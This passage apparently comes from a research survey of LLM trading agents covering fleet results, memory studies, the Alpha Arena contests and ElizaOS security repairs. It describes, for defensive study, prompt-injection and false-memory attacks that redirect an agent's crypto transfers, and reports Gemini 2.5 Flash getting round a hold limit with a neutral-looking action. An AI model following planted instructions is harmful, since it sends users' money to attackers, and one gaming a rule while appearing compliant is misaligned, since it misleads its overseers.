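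The stop only helps if it is in place, and the quota error on DXAP sometimes prevented that. Barton and colleagues want to make opening a position and protecting it a single step. Hyperliquid already offers something close to this. According to Hyperliquid's *Take profit and stop loss orders (TP/SL)*, a trader can attach a take-profit and a stop-loss order to the opening order, and the exchange places them once the opening order fills completely. But if the trader cancels a partly filled opening order, the attached orders are cancelled too, leaving the filled part unprotected.

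### Comparisons with retail traders and other models

Barton and colleagues compared the fleet with retail traders from Hyperliquid's leaderboard whose accounts held $1,000 to $100,000. The figures come from the days before 15 August.

| Measure | DXAP agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Winning round trips, four days | 41% of 353 | 50% of 16,009 |
| Median return per round trip, four days | −0.094% | +0.002% |
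| Accounts in profit, one week | 15% of 117 | 53% of 4,828 |
| Long positions as a share of entries | about 78% | about 60% |

The agents did worse even though they didn't pay for spreads or funding. But four days is a short period, and agents that mostly took long positions would do badly in any week when prices fell. A lower win rate also doesn't necessarily mean lower profit, since a trader with the 2% stop and 4% target breaks even before fees by winning a third of the time. The share of accounts in profit is better evidence, and on 12 July, a month earlier, the team had found that no DXAP user was in profit overall.

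Using a more capable model made no statistically significant difference in a June 2026 test. The team gave 416 situations that agents had faced to three models, Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7, and measured regret, the gap between the result of a model's choice and the best result available. Average regret was between 263.27 and 264.37 basis points for all three. The cheapest run, with Qwen3.7-plus, cost $8.25, compared with $203.61 for Claude Fable 5.

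The models differed in how consistently they chose trades. When the team repeated a situation three times and required a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of token or direction in 35% of cases, and the Qwen models did so in about 90% to 95%. All three models picked trades about as well as chance, so greater consistency brought no measurable gain. The test covered only seven days and measured choices in isolation, so it can't show whether a better model would keep more useful notes over several weeks.

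### What owners did with losing agents

Barton and colleagues do not report what owners did with agents that kept losing, although their database includes a history of changes to each agent's settings, which they could use to check whether owners rewrote strategies or lowered the risk slider after losses. At most 117 of the 500 or more agents were active at the same time, so owners had evidently stopped using many of them. They may have given up on losing agents, or tried out ideas and moved on.

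Simulated accounts are a poor test of capital withdrawal because an owner saves nothing by withdrawing simulated money. The six users with real money had a reason to withdraw it. Hyperliquid publishes deposits and withdrawals for every address, so a researcher who knew their addresses could check whether they did. The account balance alone would not be enough to tell a withdrawal from a trading loss. Peng examined leaderboard accounts whose value seemed to have collapsed and found that 65% of the collapses were withdrawals.

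Barton and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.018) between agents' rankings in one period and the next, so moving money from the worst agents to the best would probably have done little for these owners. The owners could have reduced their losses by withdrawing from the fleet altogether.

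## Tests that change an agent's memory or instructions and keep the model

The DXAP results could not show whether memory itself helped or hurt. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested this by giving the same model the same market data with and without a memory. Most of these tests used simulated portfolios of stocks and other conventional assets.

### How a trading memory works

Most trading memories work as a loop. When an agent makes a trade, the software records the state of the market, the action and, later, the outcome. The model then writes a short lesson about what happened. Before a later decision, the software searches the memory for the cases most similar to the current market and adds them to the prompt.

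Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making*, describe a system called META that works this way. It represents each past market state as a list of numbers $z_i$, based on recent prices and volumes, and compares it with the current state $z_t$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(z_t,z_i)=\frac{z_t\cdot z_i}{\|z_t\|\,\|z_i\|}$$

The similarity score is 1 when the two lists have the same pattern and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. META retrieves up to five past trades that score at least 0.7, along with the action, outcome and lesson of each.

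Suppose an agent buys $1,000 of a token just after its price jumped 10% in an hour on low volume. The price falls by 6%, the agent loses $60, and the model writes a note not to buy after a sharp jump on low volume. A week later, another token jumps in the same way. The software retrieves the note, and the model doesn't buy. The price then falls by 5%, so the note has saved the agent $50 plus fees.

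A month later, a rally has started, and tokens that jump tend to keep rising. The chart still looks like the one in memory, so the software retrieves the same note and the model declines the trade again. This time the price rises another 20%, and the agent misses a $200 gain. The lesson is also hard to unlearn, because unless the software tracks the trades that the agent turned down, the memory will contain one loss and no evidence against the lesson.

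Reflexion, a 2023 method from outside finance, had a model write down what went wrong in a failed attempt before it tried again. FinMem, a trading agent from the same year, ranked its memories by how recent, relevant and important they were, and adjusted their importance based on trading results.

### Telling a good lesson from a good month

A trade's outcome depends mostly on price movements, whereas in a game or a coding task the agent's own actions matter most. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) shows that this undermines the usual way of learning from trades, which is to credit a lesson with the result of the decision that used it.

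To measure what a lesson contributes, they had the model draft each decision eight times. The software retrieved four lessons and included none of them in one draft, all of them in another, and a different pair in each of the other six. Every lesson therefore appeared in half of the drafts. Its contribution is

$$c_j=\bar U_{\text{with }j}-\bar U_{\text{without }j}$$

where $\bar U$ is the average utility of a group of drafts, meaning the return after trading costs minus a penalty for risk. All eight drafts face the same market, so the part of the result that they share cancels out.

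For example, suppose the market rises, and drafts with a certain lesson score 9.8% on average while those without it score 10.2%. The lesson has lowered the average score by 0.4 percentage points, but the usual method attributes the full 9.8% to it. If the software had retrieved the same lesson just before a crash, the usual method would have attributed the losses to the lesson.

This happened throughout the historical data Wu and colleagues used. The credit usually given to a lesson had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the result of an equal-weight portfolio, which holds the same amount of every asset, but only −0.03 to 0.11 with the lesson's own contribution. An agent that learns from this credit therefore mostly learns which lessons it happened to read before the market went up.

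They then compared agents with and without memory on three sets of historical data, using the model gpt-4.1-mini:

- PortBench has 99 assets in six classes, with 20 monthly test decisions in 2023 and 2024. Its original prompt shows prices for only eight assets, so the team also tested a version that shows them all.
- InvestorBench has four stocks and cash, with 149 daily decisions from October 2020 to May 2021.
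- ClassAlloc has five asset classes, with 71 monthly decisions from May 2020 to March 2026.

The memory agents used four earlier methods, including Reflexion and FinMem. MemTrial, the team's own method, appears separately in the table.

| Average utility | Equal weight | No memory | Four earlier memory methods | MemTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench, all prices (% a month) | 2.02 | 1.60 | 1.40 to 1.63 | 1.98 |
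| PortBench, original prompt (% a month) | 2.02 | 1.07 | 1.05 to 1.26 | 2.01 |
| InvestorBench (basis points a day) | 10.45 | 8.43 | 7.29 to 8.93 | 10.40 |
| ClassAlloc (% a month) | 0.623 | 0.657 | 0.590 to 0.633 | 0.613 |

The earlier methods beat the memory-free agent in 7 of the 16 comparisons, about what one would expect if memory made no difference. Only one of the 16 results beat the equal-weight portfolio.

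MemTrial did well on the first three tests mainly because it hardly used its memory. It estimates which lessons help, and acts on them only if those estimates have predicted results on later dates better than chance. Otherwise it stays close to the equal-weight portfolio. On PortBench and InvestorBench, it acted on its memory in at most 0.6% of decisions. When Wu and colleagues gave the other agents the same fallback on those two tests, they came within 1% of MemTrial.

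On ClassAlloc, MemTrial relied on its memory in about 15% of decisions. Those decisions earned 0.05 percentage points a month less than the fallback would have (standard error 0.07), so relying on memory had no detectable benefit.

Memory did help when the team planted useful lessons in it. The test used real prices and twelve lessons, of which three were useful, six neutral and three misleading. A useful lesson moved part of the portfolio into an asset class that had a 70% chance of doing best in the next period. When lessons moved a quarter of the portfolio, MemTrial's ranking of them after ten years of monthly decisions had a correlation of 0.81 with their true quality, compared with 0.08 for the usual method. But MemTrial needed time, relying on its memory in 12% of decisions in the first year and 91% in the tenth.

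An on-chain agent that trades every few minutes would collect results much faster, but many of them would come from the same market conditions. A thousand trades in a rising week provide little evidence about what to do in a falling one.

### Better forecasts and smaller losses

Xu and colleagues report more favourable results for META. They tested its forecasts of price direction using historical four-hour data on five assets. Adding memory raised accuracy from 48% to 56% for Bitcoin, from 50% to 64% for S&P 500 futures and from 40% to 62% for Nasdaq-100 futures. Accuracy rose less for a Nasdaq-100 fund (6.5 percentage points) and crude oil (3.5 points).

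Some of the largest gain, on Nasdaq futures, comes from a weak starting point. Accuracy without long-term memory was 40%, worse than a coin toss, while QuantAgent, another system without such memory, reached 53.3% on the same futures. QuantAgent was also slightly more accurate than META on crude oil. The eight-point gain for Bitcoin is large enough to matter, but distinguishing it from chance would take about 300 independent forecasts with memory and 300 without.

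How the software searches the memory also affects accuracy. When META compared written market reports instead of numbers, its accuracy was 50% for Bitcoin, and for crude oil and the Nasdaq fund it was lower than with no memory. The reports were so alike, with average similarity scores of 0.90 to 0.91, that the search could hardly distinguish relevant cases from irrelevant ones. This result supports the decision by DX Terminal Pro's developers not to retrieve old text by similarity of meaning.

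Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a profit either, since the simulation left out fees and slippage.

In other tests, memory mainly made the agent more cautious. In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) built a system that combines reports from several models and records each trade. It adds the trade's results after 1, 7 and 14 days, and after longer periods of up to 360 days. It also calculates whether recent results are improving or worsening. One model summarizes the short-term results, another the long-term ones, and both summaries go into the next prompt.

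Li and colleagues tested a trading agent with and without memory and reflection on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024. Adding memory and reflection reduced the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, but also slightly lowered returns. An agent that invested less would show the same pattern. Comparing the agent with a memory-free one that held smaller positions throughout could show whether memory helped it choose when to be cautious.

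On DXAP, by contrast, recent profit or loss had little effect on leverage. One possible reason is that TrustTrade's software calculates the results and gives them to the model with instructions to reflect on them, while DXAP agents wrote their own notes and sometimes recorded income they had never received.

### Is the model or the agent's design more important?

Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Trade*, ran four agent designs with each of five models in Agent Market Arena, a test with live prices and simulated portfolios. The agents first built up their memories on three months of earlier data. Each then made one decision a day on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and ether from 1 August to 30 September 2025. The formula for returns left out fees.

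Qian and colleagues concluded that an agent's design affected its results more than the model did, but some of their figures make this less certain. One design, HedgeFundAgent, had exactly the same returns under all five models, including a gain of 39.66% on ether and a loss of 9.09% on Bitcoin. Qian and colleagues attribute this stability to its structure, in which sixteen sub-agents report to two managers. But five models are unlikely to make equivalent choices on four assets for two months. The match could instead mean that fixed rules determine the trades, or that the data contain an error. Results for another design, TradeAgent, varied widely by model, with returns on Tesla ranging from −38.72% with GPT-4.1 to 21.91% with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

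The evidence on memory is weaker still. Qian and colleagues take the results of DeepFundAgent, a design with memory, as a sign that memory helps an agent adapt to volatile markets. Running on GPT-4.1, it had a Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of 2.45 on Bitcoin. But it earned only 0.44% in two months, and its annualized volatility was about 1%, compared with 30% for Bitcoin, so it must have held very little Bitcoin. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same design had a return and a volatility of exactly zero.

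Staying out of the market may have been sensible, since holding Bitcoin earned 0.66% and only 2 of the 20 combinations of design and model did better. But staying out doesn't show that the agents learned from earlier trades. The four designs also differ in risk tolerance and in the number and roles of their sub-agents, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of memory.

### Prices the model may remember

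A further problem with tests on historical prices is that the model may have read about those prices in training. PortBench's test period falls mostly before gpt-4.1-mini's knowledge cutoff of June 2024, and InvestorBench's falls entirely before it. META's test and the TrustTrade comparison with and without memory also used historical data.

Wu and colleagues checked for this on ClassAlloc, which continues for 21 months after the cutoff. The memory-free agent beat the equal-weight portfolio by 0.08 percentage points a month before the cutoff and trailed it by the same amount afterwards. The change could be due to chance (p = 0.36). But when the team gave models only a date and asked about the following month, the models could recall returns from before their cutoffs and hardly any from after. Hua and colleagues describe a similar result from FinLake-Bench, in which gains on historical data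 fell after the models' cutoffs.

A model's prior knowledge of the test period matters less when both versions of an agent use the same model, since both have the same knowledge. It could still give the version with memory an advantage if the retrieved cases help the model recognize the period and recall what happened next.

Agent Market Arena avoids the problem by using live prices. So does a second TrustTrade test, in which the system made simulated trades each day from 1 January to 18 February 2026. TrustTrade had more stable results than single models, but the test compared whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The seven-week test was also too short for the long-term part of the memory, which depends on a trade's result after 90 days.

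None of these tests took place on-chain, and their numbers should not carry over directly. PortBench charged 0.15% of the amount traded, compared with 2.3% in DX Terminal Pro, so a lesson that makes an agent trade more would be much more expensive there. MemTrial also assumes that the agent's orders don't affect prices, which is reasonable for a small account trading Bitcoin but not for hundreds of agents buying the same memecoin.

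Learning from returns is probably difficult in cryptocurrency trading too. Cryptocurrencies often rise and fall together, so an agent can easily credit a lesson for gains that came from a rally. Lessons about fees should be more reliable, because the cost of each trade is known and doesn't depend on where the market goes. All of these tests concern market losses, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent would learn from an exploitation loss, which may have a much clearer cause.

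### Recovering from a crash

An agent whose memory changes gradually may adapt too slowly after a crash. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined the published designs of 15 academic trading agents and rated how well each could recover. Seven received partial credit for some form of learning, and the other eight received no credit. None of the designs included a recovery procedure triggered by a crash.

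FinMem updates its memory continuously but has no special trigger for retraining, so it treats an extreme event like any other change in the market. ContestTrade gives more influence to agents with better recent results, which doesn't help if a crash makes all of them do badly at once.

The ratings cover only what the papers describe, so a running system could have a procedure that its paper leaves out. Wang and Saxena also checked the software for the seven designs with public code, and none of it enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. Given how much a fixed stop would have helped on DXAP, adding one may be more urgent than improving the memory.

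Besides keeping notes, some systems rewrite the agent's instructions after losses. *SHARP* (2026) warns that this can make an agent worse, because a program given only profits and losses can't reliably tell a bad instruction from bad luck and may rewrite instructions that were working. The paper instead proposes a limited set of numbered if-then rules. One example cuts optimistic return estimates by 30% when the VIX, an index of expected volatility in US stocks, is above 25. After a loss, another agent tries to trace the failure to a particular rule so that the system can change only that rule. This limits the damage from a wrong diagnosis, but the diagnosis still depends on noisy returns.

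### Alpha Arena, season 1

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes Alpha Arena, a test in which the company gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. The models could trade six cryptocurrencies, including Bitcoin and ether, from 17 October to 3 November 2025. The models all had the same prompt and harness.

Four of the six models lost money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances that Nof1's founder announced. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek made money, finishing with $12,231 and $10,489. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished with $5,799, Gemini 2.5 Pro with $5,445, Grok 4 with $4,208 and GPT-5 with $4,126. The six models together lost $17,702, or about 30% of their combined starting capital.

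Every two to three minutes, the harness sent each model a new prompt with its instructions, market data and the current state of its account. According to Nof1, the models had no access to earlier market states and actions, which limited their ability to adapt or learn from mistakes.

Some information carried over through the account data, which included the model's cash, total return and Sharpe ratio. For each open position, the data also included the entry price, the model's confidence score and its exit plan, which consisted of a price target, a stop and a condition for abandoning the trade. The data left out closed positions and their exit plans, so after a loss the model had its total return but no record of the closed trades that had caused the loss.

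The harness included the plan in every prompt, which was enough to make a model consistent within a single trade. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 Bitcoin with 20× leverage and set a price target of $111,000. It held the position through 443 consecutive calls over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, until the price reached the target and the position closed automatically. The trade gained about $1,800 before fees.

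Models sometimes misunderstood their own plans. GPT-5 became unsure how to apply its phrase "EMA20 reclaim", which refers to the price moving back above an average of recent prices. A smaller Qwen model planned to take a profit of 0.5% but wrote down a price only 0.3% above its entry. It later noticed the mismatch, hesitated and kept the position instead of taking the profit. A longer memory would give models more of their own text to misread, as well as more evidence to learn from.

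### How small prompt changes affected the models

Before season 1, Nof1 found that seemingly trivial changes to the prompt could alter what the models did. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them in the opposite order, even when the prompt explained the order, and so got the direction of the market wrong. Nof1 fixed this by listing the oldest prices first. The models also made inconsistent decisions when the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, until Nof1 defined the terms in the prompt.

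Fees were a bigger problem. In early runs, the models traded too often and took small profits that didn't cover their costs. Nof1 changed the prompt to require exit plans and encourage fewer, larger positions. It also introduced leverage and tied position size to the model's confidence. Nof1 made these changes together and gives no figures for their separate effects. Leverage made losses larger, so a model could pay less in fees and still lose more overall.

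In one test, a model followed a new rule without changing its behaviour as intended. Nof1 gave Gemini 2.5 Flash access to its earlier actions and limited it to three "hold" decisions in a row. The model's reasoning included complaints about the limit. The model then used a separate action for updating its trading plan, gave a neutral justification, and went back to holding. A developer who looked only at the list of actions might have thought the rule had worked.

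Developers made these changes, as they had made the repairs before DX Terminal Pro. The tests show that a small edit to the prompt can make the same model trade quite differently, but not that a model would discover the same improvements by reading about its own losses.

### Season 1.5 and the problem of comparing seasons

The next season added the memory that season 1 lacked. It started on 19 November 2025, according to the rules of a prediction market listed on Struct, and moved from cryptocurrency to US stocks. ForkLog describes four contests, each with different instructions:

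- New Baseline gave models market news, memory and the ability to improve themselves through reflection.
- Monk Mode emphasized preserving capital and managing risk.
- Situational Awareness let models see their rank and their competitors' results.
- Max Leverage required high leverage on every trade.

Nof1 also added two models, Kimi 2 and one whose developer it did not name at first. It replaced some of the original models with newer versions, such as GPT-5 with GPT-5.1. The podcast Limitless reported that the unnamed model won all four contests, with $320,000 at stake across the season.

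Comparing a model's results in seasons 1 and 1.5 can't show how much it learned, because several things changed at once. Suppose a model had lost half its money in season 1 and made 10% in season 1.5. Memory might have helped, but the model also had news to read, may have been a newer version, and was trading stocks, which usually move less than cryptocurrencies. Stock prices might also have risen.

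Comparing contests within season 1.5 is more informative because the same models traded the same kind of assets over the same period. If a model took smaller positions in Monk Mode than in New Baseline, the instructions would be a likely reason. But the $320,000 would cover one $10,000 account per contest for each of the eight models, so a difference in profit between two accounts could easily be due to luck.

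A proper test of memory would run many copies of one model at the same time, half with memory and half without, and keep everything else the same. The number of copies needed depends on how much luck affects the results. If the returns of identical copies had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the test would need about 63 copies of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point benefit. The result would apply only to market conditions during the few weeks of the test, so researchers would have to repeat it in other periods.

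In May 2026, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that Nof1 was preparing a second full season, in which models could search the web, think for longer, use more data and take several steps before trading. If Nof1 makes all these changes at once, it will be just as hard to tell which one affected the results.

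## ElizaOS: repairing software that many agents share

DXRG and Nof1 ran the agents that used their software, so a repair reached every agent as soon as they made it. ElizaOS, by contrast, is an open-source framework that anyone can download, change and use to run an agent, and the people who repair it do not control most of those agents. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) cites the project's own estimate that agents built on ElizaOS managed more than $25 million in early 2025.

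### What ElizaOS supplies and who can change it

The security firm Zellic describes four main components of ElizaOS. Clients read and send messages on platforms such as Discord and X. Providers fetch changing information, such as the time or the contents of a wallet. Actions carry out tasks, and evaluators track progress towards goals and build long-term memory. Developers can add further abilities through plugins, one of which lets an agent send ether from an Ethereum wallet. ElizaOS doesn't give the model the wallet's private key, the secret that authorizes payments, but the model's output still determines when a transfer is made and which address receives it.

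ElizaOS also stores the agent's whole conversation history in a database, across users, platforms and restarts, and regularly adds parts of it to the prompt. A group that uses an agent to discuss trades can therefore ask it about a decision from last month. One user's message can also affect what the agent later does for somebody else.

Three groups can change an ElizaOS agent. The framework's maintainers decide what goes into each official release. Plugin authors decide how their plugins work, including what a wallet plugin checks before it sends money. The operator, who runs the agent, chooses the version, model, plugins and security settings, and writes the character file, which contains the agent's standing instructions. A maintainer can publish a repair within hours of finding a fault, but only the operator can install it.

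### The false-memory study

Patlan and colleagues at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation connected an ElizaOS agent to an X account and an Ethereum wallet. They began with a prompt injection, which is text from an outsider that the model follows as an instruction. In a reply on X, they asked the agent to send 0.001 ETH to their address, and it did. This first transfer was on Sepolia, a test network whose ether has no market value, but the agent also sent them real money when they repeated the attack on the main Ethereum network.

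The researchers stopped this attack by marking text from X as untrusted data and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. But this defence failed if the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. The agent's history then showed that a similar request had gone through, which made the attacker's request look normal.

In the next attack, the researchers used a conversation on Discord to get the agent to store false records of earlier instructions in its history. When a user on X later asked for a transfer of 0.001 ETH to one address, the agent sent it to the researchers' address instead. In a separate test, they wrote a false instruction directly into the database of an agent for Cosmos, another family of blockchains, and that agent redirected a transfer in the same way. The second method is harder because the attacker first needs access to the database.

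The study ran both memory attacks on test networks, so only the simpler prompt injection moved real money. The study therefore doesn't show that memory attacks have caused real losses, but they could in the future, because the model chooses the address in the same way on either kind of network.

### Learning from a record that may be false

The model treats its memory as a reliable account of the past, so a false record planted by a stranger influences it in the same way a useful lesson does. Patlan and colleagues found that neither ElizaOS nor the model checked where a stored record had come from.

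Memory provided some protection in the tests. ElizaOS blocked many simple injections and kept a record of the attempts, which could make it more resistant to the same wording later. But it also stored successful transfers. After a theft, the history would contain a completed payment to the thief's address, which might make the next such payment look routine and the agent easier to rob. The study did not test repeated thefts, but this would be consistent with the way a genuine transfer weakened the defence on X.

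Checking the source of every record would solve only part of the problem. Patlan and colleagues also describe a scenario in which an attacker uses many fake accounts to praise a token, waits for agents to buy it, and then sells. Those accounts could really have written the posts the agent stored, so checking who wrote each one might not reveal that the agent was wrong about how many independent people liked the token.

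Turning memory off would remove both the danger and any benefit. *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of prompt injection in agents with persistent memory, found that attack success and the persistence of planted text varied substantially between systems and models. It calls for defences that protect memory updates without preventing useful adaptation. The controlled tests found little benefit from memory for trading agents, so an operator may reasonably decide that an open-ended, shared history isn't worth the risk.

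### Defensive prompts and fine-tuning

To measure the problem across models, Patlan and colleagues built a benchmark called CrAIBench. It has 166 tasks, such as checking a price and placing an order, and 685 attacks on them. Some attacks change the recipient of a payment, while others make the agent buy a different token or change a vote. The researchers delivered the same malicious text either as data from a tool or as a record in the agent's memory.

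Attacks through memory worked better than attacks through tool data on all four models tested. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most capable of the four, attacks through tool data almost never succeeded, but attacks through memory succeeded 55.1% of the time. That rate only covers cases where a false record has already reached the prompt, so it overstates the chance of success for an attacker who must first get the record stored and retrieved. Current models may do better, because the tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the more capable ones resisted both kinds of attack better.

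Patlan and colleagues then tried several defences. One prompt reminded the model not to carry out harmful instructions from memory or tools, and another told it to ask the user before any financial transaction. Both helped much more against attacks through tool data than against false memories. d'Oleire Uquillas gives one reason in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, an account of the study for Princeton's AI laboratory. The agent would ask for permission but still fill in the attacker's address, so a user who approved the request without reading it carefully would send the money to the attacker.

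Software that scans text for injections did little better. The researchers tested three detectors with GPT-4o, and the best missed about half of the false memories. Another, DataSentinel, raised false alarms on 40% of harmless tasks. Patlan and colleagues suggest that these detectors look for commands, whereas a false memory reads like an account of something the agent has already agreed to.

Fine-tuning, or further training of the model itself, worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 3,000 harmless requests and 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added. They tested it on 31 single-step tasks and 121 attacks.

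| Result | Default prompt | Defensive prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.1% | 55.4% | 1.7% |
| User's task completed under attack | 44.6% | 19.0% | 85.1% |
| User's task completed without an attack | 83.9% | 83.9% | 87.1% |

The defensive prompt reduced the number of successful attacks from 103 to 67, but it also more than halved the number of attacked tasks in which the agent did what the user wanted. Only two of the 121 attacks succeeded against the fine-tuned model. Its advantage on tasks without an attack was one task out of 31, so the training probably did no harm there, but this is not evidence that it made the model more capable.

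These were short tasks, however, and the attacks resembled those in the training data. An attacker who knew about the training could look for a different approach. Even a low success rate may be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.7% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts would work is

$$1-(1-0.017)^{50}\approx 0.58$$

and on a blockchain one success is enough to lose the money for good. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a model that resists one false record will probably resist a similar one, so the true figure could be much lower. Still, a limit that the model can't override seems safer for large sums than a well-trained model on its own.

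### Walters's reply

ElizaOS's creator, Shaw Walters, responded to the study in an interview with Ars Technica. According to Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* (2025), Walters argued that operators can add controls that require validation and authentication before an agent makes a payment. Walters also accepted that the research raised questions about agents that gain more control over the computers they run on.

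Atharv Singh Patlan, the study's lead co-author, replied that the attack gets around defences based on a user's role. The false memory changes the destination of a transfer that somebody else requests, so when an authorized administrator asks for a payment, the money goes to the attacker.

Patlan and colleagues are right about checks on who is asking, but Walters's argument is stronger for checks on what the agent is about to do. Suppose an operator allows transfers to only three addresses and enforces this in code outside the model. A false memory could still make the model propose a transfer to a fourth address, but the software would reject it. Patlan and colleagues object that such lists are impractical for users who often pay new addresses, and that an attacker might change the list.

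A list is more practical for an agent that only trades, because it needs to reach a few exchanges and has little reason to pay strangers. DX Terminal Pro went further by giving its agents no way to withdraw funds. But restricting destinations doesn't protect the trades. In one example from the study, a false memory makes an agent copy another trader's positions at 50× leverage. The money would stay on an approved exchange while the agent took a risk its owner never chose. Preventing that would require separate limits on leverage, position size and the tokens the agent can buy.

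Walters's approach also relies on operators to add these limits, and some might start trading without them as soon as they install the wallet plugin. The framework could instead have the limits on by default, so that operators who never read the study would have them too.

### The repair of the secrets flaw

In December 2025, the maintainers dealt with a different flaw, which exposed agents' secrets. Other programs send requests to an ElizaOS server through addresses called endpoints, and by default the server did not require a login token for these requests. Version 1.6.4 had also begun copying the server's environment variables, where operators often store passwords and keys for outside services, into unencrypted settings. An outsider who could reach the endpoints could therefore read these secrets. If they included a wallet's private key, the outsider could take everything in the wallet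 without deceiving the model.

A contributor called Jin found the problem in a security audit carried out with Claude. Jin reported it on 10 December, according to the project's record of its Discord discussions (elizaOS, 2025). In its newsletter for that week, elizaOS (2025) credits another contributor, Stan, with tracing the flaw to version 1.6.4 and identifying 1.6.5-alpha.8 as the version that fixed it. It is unclear from the newsletter whether Stan wrote the fix in response to the audit or found that an earlier change had already fixed the flaw.

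The fix put the variables back into encrypted storage. According to a developer update from elizaOS (2025), the team also planned to make the login token mandatory in a later release, except where developers opted out for testing. Until then, operators had to set the token themselves. The following week, elizaOS (2025) told all users to update immediately and said versions 1.6.4 to 1.6.5-alpha.7 were affected.

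None of these updates mentions a theft. Developers seem to have found the fault by inspecting the software before a loss exposed it, as with most of the repairs before DX Terminal Pro. Omohundro expected self-improving AI to look for its own weaknesses in this way. An AI model did help to find this fault, but people decided to run the audit and release the repair. The agents that benefited had no part in the work.

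The repair was also incomplete. *@elizaos/cli is vulnerable to Insufficiently Protected Credentials* (2026), from the security company Aikido, describes a related leak in the framework's command-line tool, which could add variables from the operator's own computer to an agent's secrets. The leak affected every version from 0.0.1 to 1.7.1, and version 1.7.2 fixed it by filtering the variables. Aikido rated it low risk, but an operator who had promptly installed the December repair would have needed to update again.

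### How a repair spreads, and which agents miss it

Suppose 1,000 agents run a faulty version and a thief robs one of them. If that agent stores a note about the theft, the note does not protect the other 999. If the maintainers publish a patch and 700 operators install it, including the victim's, it also protects 699 agents that had not been robbed. Unlike memory, a patch does not depend on each model interpreting a loss correctly.

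The other 300 agents may be in more danger than before, because attackers can learn from the announcement which versions to look for. Installing the patch doesn't undo an earlier leak, so an operator whose secrets were exposed also has to replace passwords and service keys, and move any funds to a new wallet if the old wallet's private key may have leaked.

Shared software spreads mistakes in the same way. Operators who updated to 1.6.4 received the December flaw, while those on older versions avoided it. That month, the developers were also drafting a change that would let an agent carry out several actions at once, all based on the same information. This would be faster, but an agent that sold one token and bought another in the same batch might plan the purchase without knowing how much the sale had raised. The change would need testing with trading agents before it reached all of them.

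The number of operators who installed the December repair is unknown. The announcement gives no count, and one would be difficult to make because operators run their own copies and download figures don't show which agents are still active. Under elizaOS's setup instructions, operators who install from the source code select the latest release by hand, and their agents stay on that version until they change it.

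Operators also had reasons to delay installing the fix. The repaired version was an alpha, an early release for testing, and people with real money at stake often wait for a finished one. Upgrading to 1.6.5 also changed the database format, and some users got errors when their agents tried to store memories. The developer update that announced the security fix suggested temporarily going back to 1.6.4, the version that had introduced the leak, to avoid those errors. An operator who followed this advice could therefore fix the memory errors but leave secrets exposed, unless they had also set the login token.

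The release notes for version 1.6.5, as copied in NewReleases' *github elizaOS/eliza v1.6.5*, list 24 changes, and none of them is labelled as the fix for the leak. Someone who read only that list might have seen no urgent reason to upgrade.

It is even harder to get a repair into a fork, which is a separate copy of the code that somebody else develops. The fork's maintainers have to notice the repair and add it themselves, and the original patch may not fit if they have rewritten the affected part. A repair to the framework also doesn't fix a faulty third-party plugin. Official support can be limited too. For example, the security policy of Milady, a related project, provides patches only for the latest and beta releases and excludes plugins that the elizaOS organization doesn't maintain.

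### Did anyone repair the memory weakness?

By spring 2026, ElizaOS had several features that could limit the damage from a false memory, but its public documents did not describe a check on where a memory came from. The elizaOS documentation page *Trust (runtime)* describes scores that an agent can assign to the people and other agents it deals with. Operators have to switch the feature on, and can then require a minimum score before a sensitive action. This could stop a stranger from requesting a transfer directly. It would do less against the attack in the study, in which a trusted user makes the request and the false record changes the address.

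Database isolation could help more. Row-level security, which limits the entries each user can reach, appears several times in the notes for 1.6.5 and again in NewReleases' *github elizaOS/eliza v1.7.1*. If it kept a stranger's Discord messages out of the prompt when another user asked for a transfer, it would block the route the researchers used. But the notes don't describe this work as a response to the study, and operators can run ElizaOS with the isolation turned off. Isolation would also be of little use to a group that wants its agent to remember what every member has said.

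elizaOS has also written a benchmark for detecting prompt injection and social engineering, which developers can run on their own agents. A benchmark can show that a defence fails, but it doesn't protect an agent by itself. And since the detectors in the Princeton study often missed false memories even though they were built to catch injections, a good score on ordinary injections wouldn't show that an agent was safe from planted records.

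In April 2026, elizaOS (2026) recorded that an outside researcher had found further vulnerabilities and asked whether the project paid for such reports. It had no such programme. One contributor suggested posting the problem publicly, but the researcher instead described it privately to a maintainer, who confirmed receiving it. The record doesn't include details of the flaws, but it suggests that a project whose software handled millions of dollars still relied partly on unpaid outsiders to find its faults. It is unclear whether the maintainers have since added a check on the origin of memories.

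### What kinds of fault the repairs addressed

The documented repairs and protective features concern either access control, which limits who can use a function or see a piece of data, or data handling, which is how the software stores and moves information.

| Change | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage for environment variables | Data handling | Fixed in 1.6.5-alpha.8 |
| Filter on variables from the operator's computer | Data handling | Fixed in 1.7.2 |
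| Conversion of stored memories to the new database format | Data handling | In progress in December 2025 |
| Login token required by default | Access control | Planned in December 2025 |
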